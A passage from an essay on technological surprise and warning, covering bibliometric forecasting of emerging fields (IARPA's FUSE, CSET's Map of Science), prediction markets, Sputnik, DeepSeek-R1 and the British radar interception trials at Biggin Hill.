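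Software then sorts the papers into fields. A keyword search is simple, but the analyst must already know what to look for, and CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword lists take time to maintain and can go out of date. The alternative is to link each paper to the ones it cites and look for clusters, which are groups of papers with many links to each other and few to papers outside the group. A cluster can bring together papers that use different names for the same thing. ETO, which also compares the wording of titles and abstracts, divides the literature into nearly 92,000 clusters. These clusters do not always match the subjects a specialist would recognise.

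Klavans and his co-authors then measure each cluster's growth by its share of all papers, because the whole literature expands every year. If that share rises from 30 papers in 3 million to 39 in 3 million three years later, the cluster has grown by (39/30)^(1/3) − 1, or about 9% a year. They call growth above 8% a year exceptional. They measure from the year of the cluster's largest share, so that a field recovering from a bad year does not look new. Software can also estimate how new a field is from the age of the papers it cites, because scientists in a new field have little old work to build on.

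Finally, the software flags the clusters with the highest scores. Specialists then examine them to decide whether each field has a military use, which they cannot determine from its growth rate.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 3 million papers appear in a year, 30 of them matter for defence, and a detector flags 90% of those 30 and 1% of the rest. It would flag 27 papers that matter and about 30,000 that do not, so only about one flagged paper in 1,100 would matter.

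A second screen can make the list manageable. In the table, it keeps 80% of the important papers and 1% of the others. Human experts then recognise 90% of the important papers they receive and mistakenly accept 5% of the rest.

| After | Important papers left, of 30 | Other papers left | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | 27 | about 30,000 | 0.09% |
| Second screen | 21.6 | about 300 | 7% |
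| Experts | 19.4 | about 15 | 56% |

If experts spend an hour on each paper, the second screen cuts their work from about 30,000 hours, or 15 people working full time for a year, to about eight weeks for one person. But every stage loses some important papers, and by the end more than a third of them are missing.

The calculation also assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on citation counts, a fashionable but harmless paper that passes one will probably pass the other. If half of the false flags survived the second screen instead of 1%, the experts would have 15,000 papers to review. The second screen should therefore use different evidence, such as the full text, the funding source or what the scientists did next.

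Scanning clusters instead of single papers also helps, because there are far fewer clusters than papers. If the 30 papers were in 30 different clusters out of 92,000, the same detector would flag 27 important clusters and about 920 others, so 3% of its flags would be right. But one important paper may not visibly affect its cluster's growth.

### FUSE, 2011 to 2017

From 2011 to 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to build a system that would scan the entire scientific literature. The programme was called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). IARPA's *FUSE* states the programme's hypothesis that emerging technology leaves "discernible traces" in public papers and patents.

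In 2010, analysts needed months to assess a single technical area. *FUSE* (Murdick, 2010), a presentation to prospective contractors, set a target of assessing every area within 24 hours of computing, with new data each month. Experts would have to judge that more than 80% of the top-ranked areas were worth reviewing. The software would extract details such as methods, results and funders from the full text of each paper. It would then combine these details across related papers, plot how they changed over time and look for turning points. For each top-ranked area, it would provide evidence that an analyst could check.

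Murdick's example was the DNA microarray, a device that measures the activity of many genes at once. Its inventors applied for a patent in June 1989 and published in *Science* in February 1991. The company Affymetrix won government grants in 1992, the first academic papers on applications appeared in 1993, and the company's GeneChip followed in 1994. Someone who saw the importance of the *Science* paper would have had about three years before the GeneChip appeared. Genetic algorithms, a computing method that imitates evolution, took much longer, with the first papers dating from the 1950s and 1960s and no international conference until 1985.

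One FUSE team tried to predict which technical terms would spread. McKeown, Daume and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features*, used the full text of 3.8 million papers and basic records of 48 million. From papers published up to 2003, they forecast how much more often 5,923 terms would appear in three leading journals by 2007. If *r* is the average number of papers using a term in the earlier period and *f* is the later average, a growing term scored:

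*(1 − r/f) × (1 − 1/f)*

The first factor increases with growth, and the second lowers the score of terms that few papers use. A rise from 5 papers to 20 scores 0.71, while a rise from 1 to 4, also fourfold, scores 0.56. The term "microRNA", for a type of molecule that regulates genes, scored 0.91 in 2007, and "rewiring" scored 0.15.

The correlation between the forecasts and the results was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. The forecasts therefore accounted for only about 15% of the variation between terms. Without information from the text, the correlation fell to 0.32. The text helps because scientists write about an idea differently as it gains acceptance. They first announce it as the aim of a paper, then contrast it with rival ideas, and eventually mention it as background.

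This was a real but weak signal, and the test was easier than an intelligence analyst's job because it excluded rare terms that never caught on during the period. An analyst in 2003 could not have known which terms those would be.

The defence company BAE Systems built another system, which used more than 200 indicators. Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues tested how well it identified terms whose use rose sharply within three years in *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*. In Chinese patents, it found 47% of these terms, and 61% of its flags were right. Its flags were less reliable in English patents, probably because a smaller share of the terms there rose sharply. The strongest indicators were signs that a term was already spreading, so the system was better suited to confirming a trend than to finding one before it began.

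It is hard to say whether FUSE met its targets, because the teams measured different things. Klavans, Murdick and their co-authors write that the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to score the forecasts. When a field has very few papers, a handful of new ones can produce an enormous growth rate. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the data used to train the systems.

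After consulting potential users, the programme borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. A good three-day storm forecast is right about one time in three and catches about half of the storms. The critical success index combines the two figures by dividing the number of correct forecasts by the total of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses. At these rates, there are two false alarms and one miss for every correct forecast, so the index is about 25%.

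### Forecasting every field at once

Tests of such methods often involve very few technologies. Cauthen, Rai and colleagues built a classifier that distinguished emerging technologies from growing ones with an average accuracy of 84.6%, but they tested it on only six technologies, and its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100%. Klavans and his co-authors made more than a million forecasts, covering every cluster in two maps of science.

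Their formula uses four measures: how recently a cluster reached its peak share, how new its papers are, whether its authors have begun citing newer work, and how many of its papers appear in leading journals. The table gives the results for forecasts from 2014 to 2017, for clusters with at least 20 papers a year.

| Field | Clusters that grew exceptionally | Flags that were right | Growing clusters found |
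|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 46% | 68% |
| Computing | 5.3% | 43% | 65% |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 34% | 50% |
| Infectious disease | 2.2% | 31% | 43% |
| Politics, law and economics | 3.5% | 20% | 30% |

In computing, a flagged cluster was about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as one chosen at random. Eight of the ten highest-ranked computing clusters grew exceptionally, including those on software-defined networks and the internet of things. The method met the weather standard in six of nine fields.

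The test was easier than real forecasting would be. Klavans and his co-authors set the number of flags at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew exceptionally, but a real forecaster cannot know that number in advance. They also chose the formula's weights using results that included the 2014 forecasts. With only four weights and about 160,000 observations, this probably did not inflate the scores much, but it meant that the formula was not tested on a period that had played no part in choosing the weights.

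When they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year, neither map met the standard in any year. This is a serious weakness for technology warning, because new fields are almost always small. For example, the top choice in their 2018 forecasts for artificial intelligence was generative adversarial networks, a way of training AI to create realistic images. The topic already had 964 papers that year, so anyone working in AI could have named it.

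CSET adopted a version of the method for its Map of Science, described in Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. That version performed much worse in use. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that about 10% of the flagged clusters grew as predicted. In the data for the method's replacement, just under 9% of clusters were in the fast-growing group, so the old forecasts may have been little better than choosing at random. The Map flags roughly 4,600 clusters, about 5% of its total. If 10% of those flags were right, about 4,100 would be false alarms.

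In 2026 ETO described a replacement, a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. It performed much better in tests, but those tests used different clusters from the same years as the training data, not later years. A network tested this way could learn the effects of an event such as the pandemic, which affected publishing everywhere, from one set of clusters and apply them to the other. The first real test will come when the three years covered by its live forecasts have passed.

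### Starting from what a rival could defeat

Most fast-growing fields do not threaten anyone, so even a perfect forecast of growth would not be a warning. In the method described in the National Research Council's 2005 report on avoiding surprise, analysts instead start with a capability on which American forces depend and identify technologies that could threaten it. They then assess how easily an adversary could obtain each technology, how mature it is and how much damage it could do. Intelligence agencies can use these assessments to decide what to look for.

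Ufimtsev's book shows the advantage of this order. A scan for rapid growth would probably not have selected it, but an analyst who began with the assumption that radar will detect approaching bombers would have had a reason to read it.

The alternative is a general list of important technologies. In 2001 a panel sponsored by the CIA listed the technologies most likely to affect national security by 2015. According to the National Research Council, the top group included gene therapy, wireless communications, nanotechnology and software that interprets images. The image software was a good choice, since image recognition improved enormously in the following years. But nanotechnology covers so many lines of research that naming it gives an analyst almost nothing to look for.

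Planners who start with their own capabilities may not know which of their assumptions matter most, and may overlook a technology that creates a new kind of threat.

### What language models can add

Large language models could carry out the second screen, because they can read 30,000 papers at low cost. An analyst could ask the model whether each paper's result would help someone detect a stealth aircraft, or whether it removes an obstacle that engineers had thought insurmountable. These questions are closer than growth to what an intelligence agency wants to know.

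Some evidence suggests that language models can judge unfamiliar research. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered one. The models picked the real version 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Much stronger models have appeared since. But choosing between two results is easier than noticing that a result matters for a purpose its discoverers never considered.

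Other researchers use language models to look for technologies that may soon combine. Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, found that signs of new combinations appear in the language of patents before the combinations do, sometimes decades before. Such signs could have helped states foresee stealth, which needed both scattering theory and fast computers. But a sign that may appear decades before an invention is little help in deciding when to prepare for it.

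Automated lists can also be unhelpfully obvious. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia-based AI model identifies 100 emerging technologies to watch in 2026* reports that Australian researchers ranked more than 23,000 technologies. Reinforcement learning, a well-established way of training AI, came first and blockchain second.

Historical cases make poor tests of language models. A current model has learned from text that connects Ufimtsev with stealth, so asking it to assess his book would not show whether it could have recognized the book's importance in advance. A fair test would use papers published after the model's training, and researchers would have to wait years to learn which ones mattered.

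### Asking a crowd of scientists

IARPA also funded SciCast, a prediction market run by George Mason University. Participants estimated the chances of particular developments in science and technology. They could raise an estimate they thought was too low, and those with better records had more influence. At its launch, SciCast showed a slightly over 50% chance that Amazon would deliver packages commercially by drone by the end of 2017 (George Mason University, 2014). Amazon made its first drone delivery to a customer in a small British trial in December 2016, so whether the forecast event happened depends on what counts as commercial.

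IARPA's project summary, *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, reports more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions between June 2013 and June 2015. It also reports that SciCast was "up to 40%" more accurate than existing benchmarks, but that figure is the best result rather than the average, and the summary does not identify the benchmarks.

Unlike a list of growing clusters, a prediction market can estimate when a development will happen and how likely it is, but somebody must first think of the question. IARPA planned to generate many of SciCast's questions from patterns in papers and patents, which is a sensible way to combine the two methods. For example, a scan might detect rapid progress in a new kind of sensor, and forecasters could then estimate when a working model would appear. But the questions would have to be public, and a rival might learn from them what the United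 States was worried about.

### China's collection system

China has a large state system for collecting and analysing foreign science. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, one of its central organisations, dates from 1956. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, describe the system in *China's STI Operations* (2021). They argue that China turns to open sources first, whereas American intelligence agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting and give foreign science a lower priority. They propose that the United States create a national centre to analyse foreign science and technology.

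However, the United States and China may want different things from the literature. A state trying to catch up can benefit from almost any good foreign paper, so a reader who picks the wrong one wastes little, whereas a state that wants warning is looking for perhaps 30 papers in 3 million. An American centre as large as China's system would therefore still produce mostly false alarms if it used the same detectors.

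The best argument for a centre is that it could cover what the American databases leave out. ETO's Map does not include papers that appear only in journals based in China, and ETO advises caution in drawing any conclusions about Chinese research. Klavans and his co-authors suspect a similar gap in Scopus. Specialists who read Chinese could fill part of this gap.

### What publications leave out

No scan can find unpublished research, such as the German work on tabun. ETO says it has no way of knowing how much such research exists. A sudden fall in publications can indicate that research has become secret, as it did with fission.

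The published record also lags behind the research. ETO warns that its data on the last year or two are incomplete. Klavans and his co-authors think their method works best three to four years ahead, because publication delays spoil shorter forecasts and fields change too much for longer ones. A country that needs ten years to build a countermeasure would therefore have to start long before such a forecast could help.

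Machine searches are especially likely to miss papers whose value scientists or engineers recognise late. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those then at their peak went on to exceptional growth, compared with only four of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier. The definition of exceptional growth partly explains the gap, since an old field has to regain its lost share before any growth counts. Even so, a scan that favours young, growing fields will rank a neglected theory near the bottom until somebody finds a use for it.

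*Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?* followed more than 450,000 scientific concepts that first appeared between 1995 and 2014 and found that only a small proportion reached patents or drug trials. An analyst who flagged every idea neglected outside universities would therefore be overwhelmed.

A rival could also plant false signals. Suppose a small field publishes 20 papers a year and the whole literature grows by 2% a year. To exceed the 8% threshold for three years, the field needs only about 27 papers in the third year. A state could easily order a few institutes to write the extra seven, and firms known as paper mills already sell fake research. Experts who read the papers would be harder to fool, but each decoy would still take up their time. Hiding real progress might be even easier, because the institutes could hold back their best results and publish the rest at the usual rate.

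In 2016 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and National Intelligence University asked a panel, mostly of business experts, how investors spot important technologies. *Strategic Latency and Warning* (Davis, Gaç and Nacht, 2016) reports the panel's view that people may matter more than detailed knowledge of any technology, which is one reason to watch scientists as well as their papers. Investors look for someone with a "clear, ruthless vision" who can bring together money, skills and suppliers. The panel added that a technology is not a threat until somebody has a plan to use it.

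This was a panel's judgement, not a test result. Business experts remember the determined founders who succeeded, and may forget those who were just as determined but failed. The important people in the earlier cases would also have been hard to pick out. Schrader was looking for an insecticide, and Overholser was one specialist in a secret aircraft division.

Researchers' movements may be more informative than their personalities. After scientists found a practical way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004, many researchers moved into the field from related subjects such as carbon nanotubes. Klavans and his co-authors say their method does not measure who is entering or leaving a field, and they consider this a promising subject for research. Such a measure could also help analysts detect military projects. If 20 specialists in one kind of sensor left their universities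 for the same military institute, an analyst would have good reason to investigate, even if their old departments kept publishing at the normal rate.

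## Sputnik and DeepSeek as surprises with public warning signs

Evidence of a coming breakthrough helps a government only if the government acts on it. The Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 both shocked the United States, although specialists had been following public signs of them for months or years.

### What people knew before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957 using an R-7, its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The White House announced its plan on 29 July 1955. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on space travel, told reporters in Copenhagen that a satellite would be possible within two years.

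Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* reconstructs the Soviet side from declassified documents. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a 2017 article in the CIA's journal, traces what American officials knew. The table draws on both.

| Period | Soviet public statements | American intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | April: a new commission will plan a laboratory in space. August: Sedov expects a satellite within two years | December: a simple satellite is possible by 1958 |
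| 1956 | February: delegates tell a conference that American radar will spot the satellite within minutes | October: a launch is possible in early 1957 |
| January to June 1957 | A scientist expects a launch "in the next few months" | March: a launch is possible in 1957, and Moscow will probably try hard to be first. May: President Eisenhower hears of spy-plane evidence from a second missile site |
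| July to September 1957 | August: an ICBM test has succeeded. September: Sergei Korolev, the missile's chief designer, says launches are near | July: a Soviet scientist reportedly says September or October |

During 1957 a Soviet magazine even printed the radio frequencies on which amateurs could track the satellite.

Ryan and Keeley call this a successful warning, and they are right about the year. But the estimates mostly described what the Soviet Union could do. The CIA admitted in a 1958 review that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." The forecast of early 1957 was also too early, because the R-7 failed three times before its first successful flight on 21 August.

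Nobody could have known the exact date far in advance. On 20 September Soviet officials set the launch for 6 October. Korolev then noticed that American scientists would present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" that day, and suspected that it would coincide with an American launch. Soviet intelligence officers told him he was wrong, but he moved Sputnik forward by two days. Eloise Page, a CIA officer, recalled years later that by May her unit had known the launch would come between 20 September and 4 October. Hindsight probably influenced her memory, since the earliest report Ryan and Keeley found mentioning those months dates from July.

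Even the final hints before Sputnik's launch conflicted. Launius writes in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* that a Soviet scientist said his country was "on the eve" of launching a satellite, at a Washington conference that opened on 30 September. A CIA report issued the same day quoted another Soviet scientist as saying the satellite was still being tested.

### What the surprise consisted of

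Sputnik's launch did not surprise Eisenhower, but the public reaction did, even though his advisers had warned him about it. A policy paper he approved in May 1955 said that the first country to launch a satellite would gain "considerable prestige and psychological benefits". Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

Eisenhower had reasons not to race. The Army could have launched a satellite a year sooner than the Navy's Vanguard project, but Vanguard offered better instruments and kept military missile technology out of view. He also wanted a peaceful scientific satellite to establish that satellites were free to pass over other countries, which would help the United States when it launched spy satellites.

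The American public knew little of this and expected its own country to be first. *"Sputnik-like" Events* (Lehman, 2016) says that the government had publicised its own satellite without preparing people for the possibility of coming second. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, about 50 times as much as the first satellite planned for Vanguard. A rocket that could put that into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The satellite passing overhead got the attention of Americans who had largely ignored the Soviet announcement of an ICBM in August.

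Intelligence had foreseen Sputnik, and Eisenhower knew from spy-plane photographs that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in missiles. He kept the photographs secret, even after Allen Dulles, the CIA director, advised him in November to reveal that the United States could take them. Politicians began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which became a central issue in the 1960 election but turned out not to exist. The photographs could have helped to calm the alarm.

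### How Sputnik led to DARPA

Neil McElroy became defence secretary five days after the launch. He wanted one agency to control space and missile defence research, partly to stop the Army, Navy and Air Force from competing over it. On 7 February 1958 he signed the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first subjects as space, missile defence and solid rocket fuels. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* gives nuclear test detection, not solid fuels, as the third. ARPA took on both within its first two years. It soon lost most of its space work, much of it to NASA, the new civilian agency, and in 1972 it became DARPA.

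Van Atta describes ARPA's mission as keeping the American lead in military technology and preventing surprise by adversaries. It was also supposed to create surprises, as it later did with stealth. ARPA was a sensible response to slow and divided research, but such an agency could not have corrected Eisenhower's judgement about prestige. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, reached orbit a week before ARPA existed. Lehman says this was possible only because the Army had independently kept its launch options open.

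Eisenhower also appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his full-time science adviser. The appointment dealt more directly with how scientific advice reached Eisenhower.

### What DeepSeek had published

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Anyone could download R1, and it roughly matched o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI, on several tests of mathematics and programming. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips.

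DeepSeek had described most of the important techniques in public.

| Date | Publication | What a reader could learn | Time before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE | How to save computing by using only part of a model at a time | 12 months |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath | A cheaper way to train a model by trial and error | 11 months |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek could build a large, cheap model | 8 months |
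| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek had a working reasoning model | 2 months |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek was close to the best American general models | 25 days |

The method in the February paper later trained R1. A model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The training then makes better-than-average answers more likely:

*advantage of an answer = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation*

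If 16 of 64 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Earlier methods usually needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be, and doing without it saved memory and computation.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word or part of a word. DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800 chips, which exchange data more slowly than the chips sold to American companies. Its engineers compensated by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. The company reported that training took 2.79 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments and salaries, though many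 people took it as the whole cost of the model.

### Why officials were still surprised

Langan Riekhof and Lin write that R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. They blame too little contact between the two groups and a failure of imagination. Observers assumed that better models required better chips and did not consider that Chinese engineers might make up for the chip shortage by writing software to suit the hardware they had. Such software was an old idea that had gone out of fashion while computing power kept getting cheaper. The Hoover Institution says in its summary of their paper that policymakers "simply did not absorb" the information.

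The explanation fits the published record, but there is little evidence for the part about contact with researchers. To show that researchers were not shocked, Langan Riekhof and Lin cite a discussion by Stanford academics that appeared more than three weeks after R1's release and may reflect hindsight. Investors' reaction also counts against their account. Investors had a lot of money at stake and could hire any expert they liked, yet Nvidia's shares fell a month after DeepSeek had published V3's training cost. More meetings with researchers might not have been enough to prepare officials either.

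Two remarks suggest that officials were right to think chips mattered but wrong about how far behind a company would fall without the best ones. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost fitted a trend of falling training costs, and that the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show it. Amodei supports the chip controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play down its achievement.

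A third account is that DeepSeek copied through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this with OpenAI's models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distillation on an "industrial scale". That November, an American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. DeepSeek's researchers had said in 2025 that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train V3 could have contained some AI-written text.

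An accusation made in 2026 does not prove how DeepSeek trained R1 in 2024. Distillation also cannot explain how its engineers got good performance from slower chips, and o1 hid its full reasoning from users, which made it harder to copy. But if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, an official who had read all its papers would still have missed part of its method.

### Where the warnings stopped

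A government may fail to collect evidence, fail to understand it, or fail to get the right people to listen. Sputnik involved all three failures. The CIA had collected too little about Soviet missile sites to tell a congressional committee whether the August 1957 ICBM test had succeeded. That April, its analysts had seen preparations for a launch but could not tell whether the rocket would carry a satellite or a test warhead. According to Page, Colonel Jack White, who headed the CIA's missile division, refused to circulate a warning that summer because the information came from the Soviets and he did not believe anything they said. He apparently dismissed their public statements when he could have checked them against the activity at the launch sites.

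The warning reached Eisenhower, who understood it but thought a Soviet first would matter little. His response resembles the dismissals of warnings Betts described, except that Eisenhower rejected only the part about the public reaction. Congress heard less. The records of eight CIA briefings to two committees on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957 do not mention the satellite estimate, although Senator Richard Russell said senior members had been kept fully informed.

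With DeepSeek, the assumption about chips was a failure of understanding, and any secret distillation would have been a problem of intelligence collection. It is harder to say whether officials ignored warnings, because the American government has not published a comparable record of what its analysts told them before January 2025. More contact with researchers would help officials who had heard no warning much more than those who had heard one and dismissed it.

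### Remedies proposed in 2026

Langan Riekhof and Lin want policymakers to have an official devil's advocate who would make them consider and prepare for unlikely events. Their precedents include contrarian units in American and Israeli intelligence and the Catholic Church's old practice of appointing someone to argue against a proposed saint. These examples show that institutions can create such a post, but not that it prevents surprise, since Israel had its unit when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

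In a 1990 review of laboratory studies, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. But in 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people thought more originally when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part. Before Sputnik, Rockefeller and several CIA officials sincerely disagreed, but Eisenhower still chose the slower project. A devil's advocate might at least have secured a plan for what to tell the public if the Soviet Union launched first, which would have taken almost no effort.

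A red team, which plays the rival, suits a case like DeepSeek better. Langan Riekhof and Lin propose giving scientists and engineers a competitor's constraints and having them build prototypes. The best evidence for this is the Nth Country Experiment, which began at Lawrence Livermore in 1964. A few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons used public information to produce a credible bomb design in less than three years. The experiment showed what a capable group could do, but it couldn't identify which country would try.

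A similar team in 2024 could have tried to train a strong model on H800s. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2,048 of them about eight weeks, which a government could easily have afforded. But the team would also have needed DeepSeek's ideas, and if it had failed, officials might have been falsely reassured. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that red teams fail when the players know too little about a rival and act as they themselves would, which is another example of mirror-imaging.

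Their third proposal is to review policymakers as well as analysts after a surprise, asking why policymakers ignored warnings, why they had no plans and what harm their inaction caused. The response to Sputnik is good evidence that reviews can miss the problem. A congressman accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", and the agency set up a task force on Soviet missiles, even though Eisenhower had received the main warning and had chosen not to race. Senate hearings led by Lyndon Johnson examined the administration's decisions, but Johnson was a leading Democrat with an obvious interest in blaming a Republican president.

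No study that Langan Riekhof and Lin cite tests whether holding policymakers to account makes them respond better to the next warning. It could make them respond to too many warnings, since officials who expect to be punished for ignoring a real threat have good reason to spend money on threats that turn out not to exist. A fair review would also have to count the cost of false alarms such as the missile gap.

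## British radar and the Biggin Hill trials, 1935 to 1940

Sputnik and DeepSeek surprised people who had many of the facts but had not worked out what they meant. One way to work this out is to have the members of the armed forces who will use a technology practise with it alongside scientists before it is ready. In the best-known example, British airmen and scientists rehearsed intercepting bombers from 1936, using simulated radar reports because real ones were not yet available.

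### The Tizard Committee and the Daventry test

In the early 1930s Britain tried to detect distant bombers by listening for their engines. In Probert and Cox's *The Battle Re-Thought* (1991), the historian Derek Wood calls the army's sound locators useless because a flock of birds could drown out everything else. Late in 1934 H. E. Wimperis, the Air Ministry's director of scientific research, pointed out how primitive the warning system was. The ministry responded by setting up a committee to consider how recent science could improve air defence. Henry Tizard, the head of Imperial College in London, chaired what became known as the Tizard Committee. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) lists the other members as Wimperis, his colleague A. P. Rowe and two professors, A. V. Hill and Patrick Blackett.

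Newspapers had been reporting rays that could stop an aircraft's engine or kill its pilot. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio specialist, whether such a ray was possible. His assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would need far more energy than any existing equipment could produce. But Wilkins remembered a Post Office report that passing aircraft disturbed radio reception. If aircraft reflected radio waves, a receiver on the ground might pick up the echo.

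On 26 February 1935, near Daventry in the English Midlands, Watson-Watt and Wilkins used existing radio equipment to detect a nearby aircraft. Hugh Dowding, in charge of research at the Air Ministry, had insisted on the demonstration, and he then released money for development. In May a small team began work at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, with £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July it could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away. Watson-Watt's *British Radar in WW2* reproduces a photographic record from 24 July showing aircraft that the team had detected without looking for them.

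The first attempt to show that radar could help fighters intercept bombers, in 1936, was "almost disastrous", according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). Once, Dowding was watching the screens for a mock raid when he heard the bombers pass overhead.

### Practising without radar

Even a perfect radar could not, by itself, get fighters to the bombers. Fighters needed at least seven minutes to take off, even with their pilots ready, and another ten to climb high enough, according to Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day*. The German Heinkel 111 of 1937 cruised at 214 miles an hour and would cover about 61 miles in those 17 minutes. A coastal radar with a range of 39 miles would detect it only 11 minutes before it crossed the coast. The range eventually rose to 120 miles, which gave 34 minutes' warning, but the extra time was of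 little use unless somebody could tell the pilots where to go.

On 13 July 1936 Tizard asked the Royal Air Force (RAF) to test how long fighters would take to intercept a bomber if they learned its approximate position when it was ten minutes from the coast. Watson-Watt's team was also developing a radar small enough for a fighter to carry, and needed to know how close a fighter had to get for an interception to work.

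The fullest account is Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’*. She is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged the trials, and wants to restore his share of the credit, but her account of the trials comes from official records.

The trials began in August 1936 at Biggin Hill, a fighter station in Kent, with a small team of RAF officers and a scientist, B. G. Dickins. The team had no radar data until at least April 1937. British bombers played the enemy, and the officers in the operations room treated the bombers' reported positions as if they came from a radar station.

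At first the bombers flew straight, at an agreed height, from a known starting point, and fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs, or 93%. When the bombers could change course freely, the controllers had to keep working out new directions, and the fighters arrived late or missed them. Later the bombers also varied their height and finally their speed. By April 1937 the controllers had guided fighters to within three miles of a bomber flying this way on 17 of 20 runs, or 85%. It is impossible to tell from the two percentages whether the team was improving, because the later test was much harder and measured only how close the fighters came. A pilot may well see a bomber three miles away on a clear day, but not in cloud or at night.

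The trials were laborious. Arthur McDonald, one of the pilots, flew 200 hours for them, recording each flight as he made it and then analysing it, according to his medal recommendation on Air of Authority's *Air Marshal Sir Arthur McDonald*.

### From a radar plot to an interception

By 1940 the RAF had turned these rehearsals into a four-step routine. It began with a plot, an aircraft's estimated position at a given moment. At Biggin Hill the plots were simulated, but in wartime a coastal radar station measured the aircraft's distance, direction and height. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* recounts that the engineers built an automatic device to report the results, but it was so unreliable that they soon went back to the telephone.

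The second step was filtering, or combining the reports of several stations into one track for each group of aircraft. Scientists and airmen developed it at Bawdsey Manor, the radar team's new base in Suffolk, and tried it in an exercise in August 1937, when three stations were working. Wood says that without filtering, the map looked like a spider's web because each station put the same aircraft in a different place.

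The stations measured distance well but direction badly. At 60 miles, an error of five degrees misplaces an aircraft by about five miles. The Bawdsey team therefore ignored the directions where it could and used the distances from two stations. Each distance puts the aircraft somewhere on a circle around that station. The two circles usually cross at one point over the sea and one inland, and the inland point could be ruled out because the stations faced out to sea.

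Third, a controller worked out where the fighters should go. The team at Biggin Hill tried trigonometry and calculating machines, but found that an experienced officer could do better by eye. Tizard then suggested a simple rule. The controller imagined a straight line between the fighter and the bomber and measured the angle *θ* between that line and the bomber's course. He sent the fighter off at the same angle from its own end of the line. The two courses then formed the equal sides of a triangle, and if the aircraft began a distance *d* apart, each had to fly:

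*distance to the meeting point = d ÷ (2 cos θ)*

If the bomber and fighter are 40 miles apart and *θ* is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles to the meeting point. A bomber at 200 miles an hour arrives in 12 minutes and a fighter at 240 in ten, so the fighter has two minutes to get into position. With an exact calculation, the fighter would fly at about 46 degrees and meet the bomber after nine minutes. The rule delays interception by three minutes in this case, but the controller can apply it at a glance and repeat it whenever the bomber turns.

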